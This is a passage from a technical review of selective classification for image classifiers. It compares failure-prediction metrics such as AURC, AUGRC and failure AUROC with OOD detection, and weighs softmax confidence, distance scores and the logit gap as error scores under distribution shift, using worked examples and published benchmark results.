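Failure AUROC can be misleading when a method changes the classifier as well as the score. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a training method can raise failure AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect. This problem does not affect the comparison of the nine scores here, because none of them changes the classifier's answers.

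For a single classifier, AURC and failure AUROC usually rank scores in the same order. Failure AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of errors rejected against the share of correct predictions rejected. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, at equal accuracy, one score is at least as good as another everywhere on this curve exactly when it is at least as good everywhere on the risk-coverage curve. AURC and failure AUROC can therefore rank two scores differently only when the scores' curves cross.

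### How much a confident error should count

When they do disagree, it is because AURC gives far more weight to errors with low scores. An error in first place raises the risk at every later step. Among ten inputs, it adds (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.293, to AURC, while an error in last place adds 0.010. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the general rule that an error at coverage c has a weight of −ln c. The weight is 4.6 at 1% coverage, 0.7 at 50% and 0.1 at 90%.

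Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that AURC can therefore improve while both accuracy and ranking get worse. Here is a small case:

| Results, lowest score first | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 70% | 66.7% | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.269 | 0.170 |

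The upper row has higher accuracy and a better ranking, but its AURC is worse because of a single error in first place.

AUGRC is the alternative that Traub and colleagues propose. At each coverage it divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, instead of by the number of accepted ones, and then averages over coverages as AURC does. It follows directly from accuracy and failure AUROC:

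AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

A lower AUGRC is better. The original ten-input example has an AUGRC of 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09. Raising either accuracy or failure AUROC always lowers AUGRC, so the upper row of the table has the better AUGRC.

The choice of measure affects published comparisons. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking of errors scored better on AURC because the other method made a few confident errors. Most of the images that led to such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the classifier may not have been at fault. Jaeger, who recommended AURC as the main measure in 2022, coauthored this study.

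Still, the heavy weight on confident errors suits a user who will accept only the safest tenth of the inputs, since only the errors in that tenth will be accepted. A user who plans to accept 80% should compare the scores at coverages around 80%, and needs neither average to do so.

### Why OOD AUROC measures something else

OOD AUROC, reported in the previous section's benchmark table, uses the same calculation with different labels. It compares OOD inputs with ID inputs, regardless of whether the classifier got them right.

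Suppose five of the ten inputs are photos like the training data and five are cartoons, with the cartoons in positions 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9. The cartoon has the higher score in 11 of the 25 cartoon-photo pairs, so the OOD AUROC is 44%, worse than guessing, although the failure AUROC is 95.8%.

Now take a perfect OOD detector that gives every photo a score of 0 and every cartoon a score of 1. Its OOD AUROC is 100%. To get its failure AUROC, compare the four wrong answers (three cartoons and one photo) with the six right ones (two cartoons and four photos):

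- The three wrong cartoons outrank the four right photos, which gives 12 pairs in the correct order.
- The wrong photo ranks below the two right cartoons, which gives none.
- The other ten pairs are ties, which count as five.

The total is 17 out of 24, or 71%. The detector does better than guessing only because the classifier makes more errors on cartoons.

Müller and colleagues separated these effects by computing OOD AUROC twice, once with only the correctly classified OOD inputs and once with only the misclassified ones. Ideally, the AUROC for correctly classified inputs is 50% or less, because the user wants to accept them as readily as ID inputs. For misclassified inputs, it should be 100%. In their tests, logit-based scores were better at keeping correct answers but worse at filtering out wrong ones.

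Under new-class shift the two kinds of AUROC are closer, because every OOD input is an error. However, giving a misclassified ID image a low score still raises OOD AUROC and lowers failure AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving out misclassified ID images when testing how well a score detects unknown classes.

### The admissibility criterion

Müller and colleagues define an admissible score as one for which selective accuracy "decreases monotonically" as the threshold rises, under any mild covariate shift. Almost every curve measured on a finite sample violates this somewhere, as the example does at 70%, so the criterion has to apply to the underlying distribution.

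One might expect an admissible score to have a stronger property, namely that inputs with higher scores are more likely to be wrong. This does not follow. Suppose that a score divides the inputs into three equal groups:

| Group | Accuracy in the group | Accuracy of all groups so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 100% | 100% |
| Middle scores | 60% | 80% |
| Highest scores | 70% | 76.7% |

Selective accuracy falls at each step, even though the highest-scoring group is more accurate than the middle one. A running average falls whenever the next group is below the average so far, and the highest-scoring group's 70% accuracy is below the 80% average of the other two groups. A user who keeps two thirds of the inputs by following the score gets 80% accuracy, while keeping the lowest- and highest-scoring groups would give 85%.

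The property can also disappear when the mix of inputs changes. If a new domain has 10% of its inputs in the lowest group and 45% in each of the others, the running accuracy goes from 100% to 67.3% and then up to 68.5%, even though the accuracy within each group hasn't changed. The criterion holds under every possible mix only if accuracy falls from group to group. How strict the criterion is therefore depends on which shifts count as "mild", a term Müller and colleagues don't define precisely.

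If "decreases monotonically" allows a flat curve, a random score also satisfies the criterion, even though it does not rank errors at all. Accuracy within narrow bands of the score is therefore worth plotting alongside the cumulative curve, which can hide a group of easy inputs with high scores that the bands would show.

### What Proposition 3.1 assumes

In Proposition 3.1, Müller and colleagues derive two statements from the criterion. A_ID and A_OOD are the classifier's accuracy on all ID and all OOD inputs, and A_ID(α) and A_OOD(α) are its accuracy on the accepted ID and OOD inputs.

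- (a) Suppose there is a threshold α* such that, for every α up to α*, the ID and OOD inputs in the competence region cover the same part of the input space and the classifier is equally accurate on both. Then A_OOD(α) ≥ A_ID for α below α*.
- (b) As α grows without limit, A_OOD(α) approaches A_OOD.

Part (b) is true of any score, admissible or not, because a large enough threshold accepts everything.

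The proof of part (a) starts from the assumption that A_OOD(α) = A_ID(α) for α below α*. Selective accuracy on ID data falls as α rises and ends at A_ID, so A_ID(α) ≥ A_ID, and therefore A_OOD(α) ≥ A_ID.

Part (a) assumes most of its conclusion. A hospital that installs a classifier wants to know whether accepted scans from its own patients are as easy to classify as accepted scans from the old hospital, and part (a) assumes that they are. It adds only that accepted ID inputs are at least as easy as ID inputs in general, which a user can check with labelled ID data and no theorem.

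Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of all ID scans and 99% of the accepted ones. If it is also right on 99% of the accepted new scans, the proposition's conclusion holds, because accuracy on those scans is at least the 95% accuracy on all ID scans. If it is right on only 80% of the accepted new scans, the assumption is false and the proposition doesn't apply. The user can't tell these cases apart without labels from the new hospital, and the proposition doesn't help to find α*.

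At an ordinary threshold, typical accuracy on the accepted cartoons was about one percentage point below the overall ID accuracy. The conclusion of part (a) was therefore slightly wrong in this test, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed.

### What an ideal score would be

Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer for input x is wrong. Franc and colleagues prove that, for any fixed classifier, accepting the inputs with the lowest r(x) gives the lowest possible selective risk at a given coverage. To see why, suppose a rule accepts a group of inputs with a 30% error probability and rejects an equally large group with a 10% error probability. Swapping the groups lowers the risk and leaves coverage the same. Once every accepted input has a lower r(x) than every rejected one, no such swap can lower the risk.

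The same order also gives the highest coverage for a given limit on risk, and it solves Chow's problem of minimising the total penalty for errors and rejections, though the threshold differs. Any strictly increasing function of r(x) gives the same order and is equally good, so rescaling a score with such a function can't improve its failure AUROC or its curve.

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) derive the ideal score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses, which here are that the answer is right and that it is wrong. Let p_w(x) be the density of x among wrongly classified inputs and p_c(x) its density among correctly classified ones. Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, a threshold on the ratio p_w(x)/p_c(x) accepts the fewest wrong answers. Heng and Soh use the inverse, p_c(x)/p_w(x), because their scores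 are higher for more trustworthy answers.

The two descriptions of the ideal score are equivalent. By Bayes' rule:

r(x) / [1 − r(x)] = [(1 − a)/a] × [p_w(x)/p_c(x)]

The left side rises with r(x), and (1 − a)/a is a constant, so ranking inputs by r(x) or by the density ratio gives the same order. Suppose accuracy is 80%, and night-time photos make up 30% of the wrongly classified inputs and 5% of the correctly classified ones. The density ratio is 6, the odds of an error on a night-time photo are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, and so r is 60%.

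Nobody knows r(x) for real images, but the formula helps explain when practical scores work. Heng and Soh show that softmax confidence is ideal if it equals the probability of a right answer for every input. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time on average. Those answers could be an equal mix of two kinds of image, one that the classifier always gets right and one that it gets right 60% of the time. An ideal score would separate the two kinds, but softmax confidence is 80% for both.

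An ordinary distance score contains no information about where the classifier's errors lie. Heng and Soh therefore propose Δ-KNN, which compares the distance to the nearest correctly classified training examples with the distance to the nearest misclassified ones. They prove that its ranking approaches the ideal one as both sets grow, under some conditions on the densities and the number of neighbours. If the classifier makes very few training errors, the misclassified set will be small.

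A change of domain does not alter r(x) for a particular image, as long as the image would have the same true label in both domains. But a practical score gives many different images the same value. If a larger share of those images are difficult in the new domain, the error rate at that value goes up.

### Why the ideal OOD score is different

The ideal score for OOD detection is also a ratio of densities. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best detector puts a threshold on p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which compares how common an input is in the new source and in the old one. Neither density depends on the classifier, so replacing the classifier with one that makes different errors would change the ideal incompetence score but not the ideal OOD score.

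Suppose a hospital group sends equal numbers of scans from an old scanner (ID) and a new one (OOD). One in ten scans from each scanner is blurred, and blurred scans from the two scanners look the same.

| Kind of scan | Share of all scans | p_ood/p_id | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, old scanner | 45% | 0 | 2% |
| Blurred, either scanner | 10% | 1 | 40% |
| Sharp, new scanner | 45% | infinite | 5% |

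The overall error rate is 7.2%. The ideal OOD score rejects the sharp scans from the new scanner first. This lowers coverage to 55% and raises the error rate on the accepted scans to 8.9%, because blurred scans make up a larger share of them. The ideal incompetence score rejects the blurred scans first, which leaves coverage at 90% and lowers the error rate on the accepted scans to 3.5%.

The two ratios are identical when the classifier is right on every ID input and wrong on every OOD input, because then p_w = p_ood and p_c = p_id. A very accurate classifier comes close to this when its OOD inputs belong to unknown classes. Under covariate shift, an OOD score is useful for predicting errors only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs are also harder to classify.

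Paplhám and colleagues also compared the tasks in practice, using fourteen methods for estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about fifty people. They ranked the methods by OOD detection, by rejection and by how well they found avoidable error, the part of the expected loss that a perfect predictor would not incur. With log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the rankings for rejection and avoidable error were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation between the rankings for OOD detection and avoidable error was only 0.18 on near-OOD images and 0.04 on far-OOD images.

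## What rejecting high-score inputs achieved on 32 new domains

How well an OOD score predicts errors depends on the new domain. In the 2023 study that set out the use of OOD scores as incompetence scores, Müller and colleagues tested this on 32 domains the classifiers had not seen in training, including the cartoons.

### How the study worked

The 32 domains come from six image collections:

| Collection | Images | Domains |
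|---|---|---|
| PACS | Objects and animals as photos, art, cartoons and sketches | 4 |
| VLCS | Photographs from four older collections | 4 |
| OfficeHome | Office and household objects in different visual styles | 4 |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals in camera-trap photos from different places | 4 |
| DomainNet | Objects in styles from photographs to quick line drawings | 6 |
| SVIRO | Computer-generated back seats of different car models | 10 |

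Müller and colleagues held out one domain at a time:

1. They trained a classifier on the other domains of the same collection.
2. They computed an incompetence score for separate ID images and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that the rule accepted 95% of ID images.
3. They applied the same threshold to the held-out domain and compared accuracy on the accepted images with accuracy on all of them.

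Müller and colleagues did this with nine classifiers and nine scores, for a total of 9 × 9 × 32 = 2,592 experiments. All nine scores can use the same trained network, so there are only 288 combinations of classifier and domain. They also tried a threshold learned for a target accuracy, but the results below use the 95th percentile.

Each experiment gives three figures. One is coverage on the new domain. The other two are differences in accuracy, in the notation of Proposition 3.1:

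OOD-Gain = A_OOD(α) − A_OOD

ID-Gain = A_OOD(α) − A_ID

OOD-Gain is the accuracy on accepted images minus the accuracy on all images from the new domain, so it measures the effect of rejection. ID-Gain instead subtracts the accuracy on ID data. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of ID images, 75% of all images from the new domain and 90% of the accepted ones. OOD-Gain is then 15 percentage points and ID-Gain is −5. Rejection has recovered most of the lost accuracy, but a user who expects 95% accuracy on the accepted images will get only 90%.

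The two gains always differ by A_ID − A_OOD, the accuracy lost by moving to the new domain. This difference is the same for every score (20 points in the example), so both gains rank the scores in the same order for a single classifier and domain. ID-Gain also shows whether the accepted answers are as reliable as the classifier's usual ones. Part (a) of Proposition 3.1 guarantees an ID-Gain of at least zero when its assumptions hold.

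### Typical gains

The table gives median results for two scores on two of the collections.

| Collection | Score | Coverage | OOD-Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Softmax confidence | 84% | 7 points |
| PACS | Deep-KNN | 66% | 11 points |
| TerraIncognita | Softmax confidence | 85% | 4 points |
| TerraIncognita | Deep-KNN | 37% | 32 points |

The gain of 32 points is large, but it requires rejecting most inputs. Out of 1,000 photos from a new camera trap, Deep-KNN would leave 630 for a person to label, while softmax confidence would leave 150. A biologist who only needs a reliable sample of sightings might accept that, but one who uses the classifier to avoid labelling photos by hand probably wouldn't.

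On VLCS, no score had a median gain above 2 points. Under the same rule, the benefit of rejection ranged from almost nothing to a third of all answers. Results also varied within collections. Deep-KNN gained 14 points on the cartoons, more than its median gain across PACS.

Two feature-based scores, the Gaussian mixture and the PCA reconstruction error, were weak and did not do as well as Deep-KNN. The mixture's need for data and the PCA error's failure to detect extreme values may partly explain this. Neither problem is specific to shifted data, so a user would have reason to avoid both scores even if the new domain were only slightly different.

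### Domains where rejection barely helped

Rejection hardly improved accuracy on LabelMe, a VLCS domain of everyday scenes. A likely reason is that all four VLCS domains consist of photographs, so a LabelMe street scene resembles the photographs the network was trained on. But the scene may show a car, a person and a chair at once, and the correct label depends on which one the collection's makers meant to label. The distance to the training images doesn't reflect this kind of error.

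The opposite problem occurred in DomainNet's quickdraw domain, which contains rough line drawings made in a few seconds that look very different from the training images. Even on the accepted drawings, accuracy was about 48 points below ID accuracy, so a low score did not mean that the classifier was working as well as usual.

Part of that shortfall comes from the classifier's low accuracy on the whole domain, which limits what even a perfect ranking can achieve. If a classifier gets 15% of the drawings right and the threshold accepts half of them, selective accuracy is at most 30%. To reach 60%, the user would have to reject at least three quarters of the drawings. ID-Gain can be very poor because the classifier gets most inputs wrong in the new domain, because the score ranks errors badly, or because the threshold accepts too many inputs. A user needs to see the whole curve to tell which.

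Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't give a favourable trade-off in every domain. They assume a mild shift throughout, but the shift to quickdraw is arguably not mild. A user can't check this assumption without labels, and the 95th-percentile rule can fail without any visible sign when the shift is too large. It still accepts some drawings, and most of the classifier's answers on them may be wrong.

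### Better ranking, or a stricter threshold?

The table of medians is a poor guide to which score is best because each score accepts a different share of the new domain. The 95th-percentile threshold fixes coverage only on ID images. Deep-KNN accepted 66% of the PACS images and softmax confidence accepted 84%, so their gains of 11 and 7 points were measured at different coverage levels. A score can have a higher OOD-Gain because it ranks errors better or just because it rejects more inputs. In the earlier ten-input example, the same score gained 15 points at 80% coverage and 40 points at 50%.

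It is possible to get some idea of what happened on PACS by counting images. Suppose that a classifier labels 80 out of 100 images correctly, and apply the median coverages and gains to them. (Medians of separate quantities needn't come from the same experiment, so this is only an illustration.)

| | Softmax confidence | Deep-KNN |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, right | 73 | 60 |
| Accepted, wrong | 11 | 6 |
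| Rejected, right | 7 | 20 |
| Rejected, wrong | 9 | 14 |

Deep-KNN rejects 18 more images than softmax confidence. It catches five more errors and loses 13 more right answers. A stricter softmax threshold that also rejected 34 images would match Deep-KNN if five of the 18 newly rejected images were misclassified, an error rate of 28%. That rate is plausible, because the error rate over all images is 20%, and more than half of the first 16 images that softmax confidence rejected were misclassified. Deep-KNN's lead on PACS may therefore be due entirely to its stricter threshold.

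The same calculation is more favorable to Deep-KNN on TerraIncognita. Softmax confidence rejected 15% of the photos, and their error rate was about 23 points above the average for the domain. To match Deep-KNN at 37% coverage, it would have to reject another 48% with an error rate about 18 points above the average. That is almost as high as for the first 15%, although error rates usually fall as a threshold moves into more ordinary images, so some of Deep-KNN's lead here may come from better ranking.

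Comparing the scores at equal coverage would settle this. Müller and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage for PACS and TerraIncognita, and in those plots ViM and maximum logit offer about equally good trade-offs. ViM uses the features and maximum logit doesn't, so the plots are weak evidence that feature-based scores are better at ranking errors in general. The other four collections have no such curves, so their scores can be compared only at the fixed percentile.

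Using a fixed percentile is defensible in practice because, on the first day in a new domain, a user has only ID data to set a threshold with. The medians show what would happen with each score if the user rejected 5% of ID images. A stricter softmax threshold would reject more than 5%, which matters if the classifier still receives familiar images alongside the new ones, as it would in a hospital that keeps its old scanner. If all the images come from the new domain, the share of ID images rejected is irrelevant. The user can then collect a batch of unlabelled images, choose how many a person can check, and use any of the scores to reject that many.

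### The right answers that rejection loses

According to an appendix to the study, rejecting images with feature-based scores removed more errors than rejecting them with logit-based scores, but also more correct predictions. On PACS, for example, Deep-KNN removed 14 errors and 20 correct predictions, while softmax confidence removed 9 errors and 7 correct predictions.

This is to be expected of any score that rises for every image in a new style, whether or not the classifier can label the image correctly. It also explains why the separate OOD AUROCs for correct and incorrect predictions can't show which score ranks errors better. Adding the same amount to every cartoon's score would raise both AUROCs without changing the order of the cartoons.

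Whether the extra rejections are worthwhile depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and c to a rejection. Deep-KNN's 18 extra rejections on PACS prevent five errors, so they reduce the total penalty if c is below 5/18, or about 0.28. The same trade would be worthwhile if missing a tumour were a hundred times as bad as taking a second look at a scan, but probably not for sorting holiday photos.

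*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports a similar conflict for seven OOD detectors on ImageNet. The test included photographs from unknown classes and ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. The classifier still labelled many of the damaged photographs correctly. With every detector, a threshold that rejected a large share of the photographs from unknown classes also rejected a large share of the correctly labelled damaged ones.

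### Adding unknown classes

In their open-world test, Müller and colleagues added images from unknown classes, which made up as much as 25% of the test images. This lowers accuracy before rejection and so leaves more room for improvement. If a classifier is right on 80% of images from known classes, its accuracy drops to 60% when a quarter of all images are from unknown classes. A score that rejected all of those images and nothing else would have an OOD-Gain of 20 points at 75% coverage, even if it could not detect errors on the known classes.

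ViM gained the most in this test. That fits its design, since an unknown object may well have unusual features even when softmax confidence is high.

ViM's success did not carry over to a larger network. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) tested EVA, a large vision transformer, on a mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs and pictures from other classes, which made up about a quarter of the total. AURC was 10.8% with nearest-neighbour distance, 12.6% with softmax confidence and 13.4% with ViM. Averaged only over coverages up to 10%, it was 1.2% with nearest-neighbour distance and 13.1% with softmax confidence. So a user who accepted only the tenth of inputs with the highest softmax confidence would still have accepted some pictures of unknown objects.

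Unlike in the test by Müller and colleagues, the known objects in this test did not change in style. The task was therefore easier with nearest-neighbour distance, which had to separate familiar photographs from unknown objects but did not also have to accept known objects in an unfamiliar style.

The type of network also affects which score works best. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared scores by AURC and AUGRC on classifiers trained on four collections of small images. For errors on ID images, simple scores based on the class probabilities were best with both convolutional networks and vision transformers. With OOD collections added, the best scores differed between the two types of network. On convolutional networks, scores that use the gap between the leading classes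 did best when the OOD images were similar to the training data, and scores that use the geometry of the features caught up as the images became less similar. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best were mostly scores that measure what a reconstruction of the features leaves out, a family that includes the PCA error and ViM. A score that was weak on one set of networks may therefore be worth testing on another.

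### Classifiers trained for robustness

The nine classifiers also allowed a test of training methods. Plain training, or empirical risk minimization, pools the images from all the training domains and minimizes the average loss. Domain generalization researchers have developed many alternatives meant to keep accuracy high in new domains. One, for example, gives extra weight to whichever training domain the classifier currently handles worst.

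Müller and colleagues found that classifiers trained for robustness did no better inside the competence region than classifiers with plain training, a result they call surprising. Robust training could still make a classifier more accurate on high-scoring images, but that would not help a user who rejects those images. It could also enlarge the competence region, so that the user gets more answers of the same quality.

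The second possibility limits what we can conclude from the result. Each classifier has its own features and threshold, and therefore its own competence region. Two classifiers can be equally accurate inside their regions but accept different images, or different numbers of them. A developer choosing between two training methods should therefore compare whole coverage-accuracy curves on held-out domains. Still, robust training takes extra effort, and the result is a reason to want evidence that it improves accuracy at the same coverage before using it in a system that will reject unfamiliar inputs anyway.

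### Later tests on camera traps

No later study has repeated the 32-domain experiment in full, but several have tested the same scores with measures that don't depend on a fixed ID percentile. The test closest to TerraIncognita is by Liang and colleagues, who used FLYP, a fine-tuned image-text model, to classify photos from iWildCam, another camera-trap collection. About 84% of the test photos came from new places and the rest from places in the training data. The table gives the average error rate on accepted photos, in percent, for this test and for a test of EVA on a mix of ordinary and artificially damaged ImageNet photos.

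| Score | iWildCam, coverage up to 10% | iWildCam, all coverages | ImageNet, coverage up to 10% | ImageNet, all coverages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1.4 | 10.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 8.2 | 10.7 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| ViM | 7.0 | 12.2 | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Maximum logit | 25.5 | 27.9 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Energy | 36.1 | 34.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |

On the camera-trap photos, nearest-neighbour distance was slightly worse than softmax confidence over all coverages and far worse at low ones. It showed no sign of the 28-point lead in OOD-Gain that Deep-KNN had on TerraIncognita, although the comparison isn't quite fair to it. Liang and colleagues measured distances between logits instead of features, and they fitted the distance score and ViM on only a small sample of ID images, five times the number of classes. On the familiar places alone, the average error rate was 15.3% with nearest-neighbour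 distance and 10.0% with softmax confidence, so including the new places narrowed the gap.

On iWildCam, the classifier was wrong about as often on the inputs that maximum logit and energy rated most trustworthy as it was on all inputs. Müller and colleagues had found maximum logit about as good as ViM on TerraIncognita, which contains the same kind of photo. The subject of the pictures is therefore not enough to predict which score will work. One possible reason for the difference is how the network was trained.

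On ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance was much better than softmax confidence for a user who accepts only the safest tenth of inputs, but somewhat worse over all coverages. Liang and colleagues' own score, the gap between the two largest logits, beat both, with 0.2% at coverages up to 10% and 4.8% over all coverages. On iWildCam it only matched softmax confidence, at 10.0%.

### Newer networks and foundation models

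Distance scores did less well in the largest recent comparison. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 19 existing scores on ImageNet classifiers under 77 shifts. The table gives the mean failure AUROC, in percent, for seven of the scores that Müller and colleagues used.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
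| Maximum logit | 80.2 | 80.8 | 78.5 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| ReAct | 77.1 | 79.0 | 66.4 |
| ViM | 70.7 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 |
| Deep-KNN | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |

Softmax confidence was the best of the seven scores on all three networks. Deep-KNN was no better than guessing on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing. A stricter threshold can't fix this, because both scores rank the inputs poorly.

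These shifts differ from the ones in the 2023 study. Of the 77, 75 are artificial corruptions of the same photographs, such as noise and blur, with each type applied at five strengths. The other two are a set of photographs that classifiers find especially difficult and a set of artistic renditions. A mean over all 77 therefore mostly measures how well the scores perform on damaged photographs, and gives little evidence of how well they perform on cartoons or new camera sites.

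The number of classes may be another reason for Deep-KNN's poor result. PACS has seven classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, many of them similar breeds or tools. Deep-KNN measures the distance to the nearest training image of any class. If a classifier mistakes one breed of dog for another, the picture probably has close neighbours among the training images of both breeds, so the distance is small and the input looks safe despite the error. Shin and Kim found that comparing an image only with training images of the predicted class helps. On ViT-B/16, this raised failure AUROC on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 5.6 points on average, for distances computed on the part of the features outside the main directions.

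Heng and Soh extended the comparison to EVA and to a version of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images and can classify pictures by matching them to class names. Each of their test sets mixes ordinary ImageNet photographs with shifted images. With EVA, the distance scores were slightly worse than softmax confidence on most sets but better on sketches, where AURC was 7.2% with nearest-neighbour distance, 7.3% with Mahalanobis distance and 8.2% with softmax confidence. Of these sets, the sketches are closest to the drawing styles of PACS, which suggests that distance helps with some changes of style. With CLIP, however, nearest-neighbour distance did worse than softmax confidence on the same sketches, with an AURC of 14.1% compared with 12.3%.

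Over all seven test sets, CLIP's average AURC was 9.8% with nearest-neighbour distance and 8.4% with softmax confidence. Δ-KNN, which also uses the distance to misclassified training examples, lowered it to 5.9%. The features of a foundation model therefore contain information about its errors, but the distance to familiar images alone recovers only part of it. Δ-KNN needs labelled examples, including enough misclassified ones to compare with, but the set can be small. When Heng and Soh added the gap between the two largest logits to Δ-KNN, 1% of the labelled ImageNet images was enough to beat the gap alone, with an AURC of 4.6% against 4.8% on ordinary photographs.

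## Choosing between softmax confidence and distance scores, or combining them

Softmax confidence requires no extra computation and ranked errors better than distance scores on most of the newer networks, though not in every test. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether OOD scores are the right tool for predicting errors or whether the classifier's own confidence is enough.

### The case against OOD scores

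Jaeger and colleagues attribute the mismatch between OOD benchmarks and error prediction to the labels used to test the scores. OOD benchmarks label inputs by where they came from, whereas error prediction needs labels for whether the classifier got them wrong.

Most papers on OOD detection test only new-class shifts, which hides the difference between labeling inputs as outliers and labeling them as classifier errors. Under these shifts, the two labels disagree only on misclassified in-distribution inputs. Under covariate shift, they can disagree on most inputs. Jaeger and colleagues do accept the outlier label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier to check.

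A score can become better at detecting OOD inputs by becoming worse at predicting errors. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and used nature photographs from other classes as OOD inputs. Energy separated these photographs from ID images better than softmax confidence did. But when they kept only the correctly classified ID images, the AUROC was almost the same, at 94.1% for energy and 94.2% for softmax confidence. Energy's advantage came from scoring misclassified ID images as more familiar than softmax confidence did. This made it worse at separating misclassified ID images from correctly classified ones, with an AUROC of 82.1%, compared with 90.4% for softmax confidence.

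### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to test scores against the failure label. They trained classifiers on six image collections and tested them on ID images, damaged images, new sub-classes and new classes. In a sub-class shift, the test images belong to a known class but to a variety missing from the training data, such as a new breed of ape, so the classifier can still give the correct answer. The scores came from several research fields and included extra network outputs trained to predict the network's own errors. For new-class shifts, the researchers left out misclassified ID images.

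The table gives some of the results for a vision transformer as AURC times 1,000, so 105 means an average error rate of 10.5% on accepted inputs.

| Test | Shift | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, familiar sub-classes | None | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS, new sub-classes | Covariate | 105 | 159 |
| iWildCam, new camera sites | Covariate | 70.6 | 170 |
| Tissue scans, new hospital | Covariate | 62.5 | 95.1 |
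| CIFAR-100, damaged images | Covariate | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| House-number digits, held-out digits | New class | 147 | 124 |
| CIFAR-100, other photographs added | New class | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers added | New class | 456 | 470 |
| iWildCam, held-out animals | New class | 267 | 360 |

Softmax confidence performed best on all six covariate-shift tests and all six in-distribution tests, while Mahalanobis distance performed best on most of the new-class tests. This fits what each score measures, since a distance score reacts to any change in appearance, whereas softmax confidence compares only the known classes and can be high for an object that belongs to none of them.

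None of the published methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range of shifts. But Mahalanobis distance was the only distance score in the benchmark, so its losses don't show that other distance scores would also lose. Small changes to softmax confidence also mattered. Monte Carlo dropout, one such variant, averages the softmax outputs of 50 runs, each with random parts of the network disabled. On the vision transformer, it lowered the figure for held-out iWildCam animals from 267 to 163, but raised it for new camera sites from 70.6 to 145.

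### Does the pattern hold in newer tests?

Other tests also favour softmax confidence under covariate shift. In the 2026 test by Shin and Kim, it was the best of seven scores under 77 shifts. Liang and colleagues tested a text classifier that predicts star ratings from Amazon reviews, on a mix of familiar and new reviewers. AURC, where lower is better, was 14.0% with softmax confidence and 20.1% with nearest-neighbour distance. The sketches in the test by Heng and Soh are an exception, because distance scores did better on them with EVA.

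Which score better rejects inputs from unknown classes depends on how different those inputs look from the known classes. In tests by Xia and Bouganis, with the threshold set to accept 95% of correctly classified in-distribution images, ViM wrongly accepted 0.3% of random-noise images, compared with 57% for softmax confidence. ViM did worse on photographs of classes similar to the known ones, accepting 80% of them, compared with 60% for softmax confidence.

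*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) helps explain why distance scores are so inconsistent. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images. Users couldn't do this in advance, because it requires examples of the OOD images, but it shows roughly how well the features can distinguish the two groups. On unknown classes similar to those in ImageNet, even this classifier had an AUROC below 95% with the largest network they tested.

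Mahalanobis distance did even worse, largely because it also counts feature directions that don't help separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions for each OOD collection, its OOD AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped detect one collection made detection worse on others, so a user who doesn't know which new classes will appear can't choose the directions in advance.

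These experiments test OOD detection, so they don't show which score ranks errors best, but they weaken the argument for choosing a distance score just because new classes are likely. Two hybrid scores, ViM and a plain sum of softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, weren't consistently better than their rivals either.

### The gap between the two largest logits

Some of the weakness of softmax confidence comes from the softmax formula rather than the logits. Suppose input A's top logit leads one rival by 2 and the rest by a very wide margin, while input B's top logit leads four rivals by 2.5 each. Softmax confidence is 0.88 for A and 0.75 for B. Multiplying all the logits by 5 leaves the classifier's labels unchanged but gives B the higher confidence.

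Liang and colleagues point out that the ranking, and therefore AURC, depends on an overall scale that has no natural value. They propose using the gap between the two largest logits, which ranks inputs the same way at any scale. As an incompetence score:

s = −(largest logit − second-largest logit)

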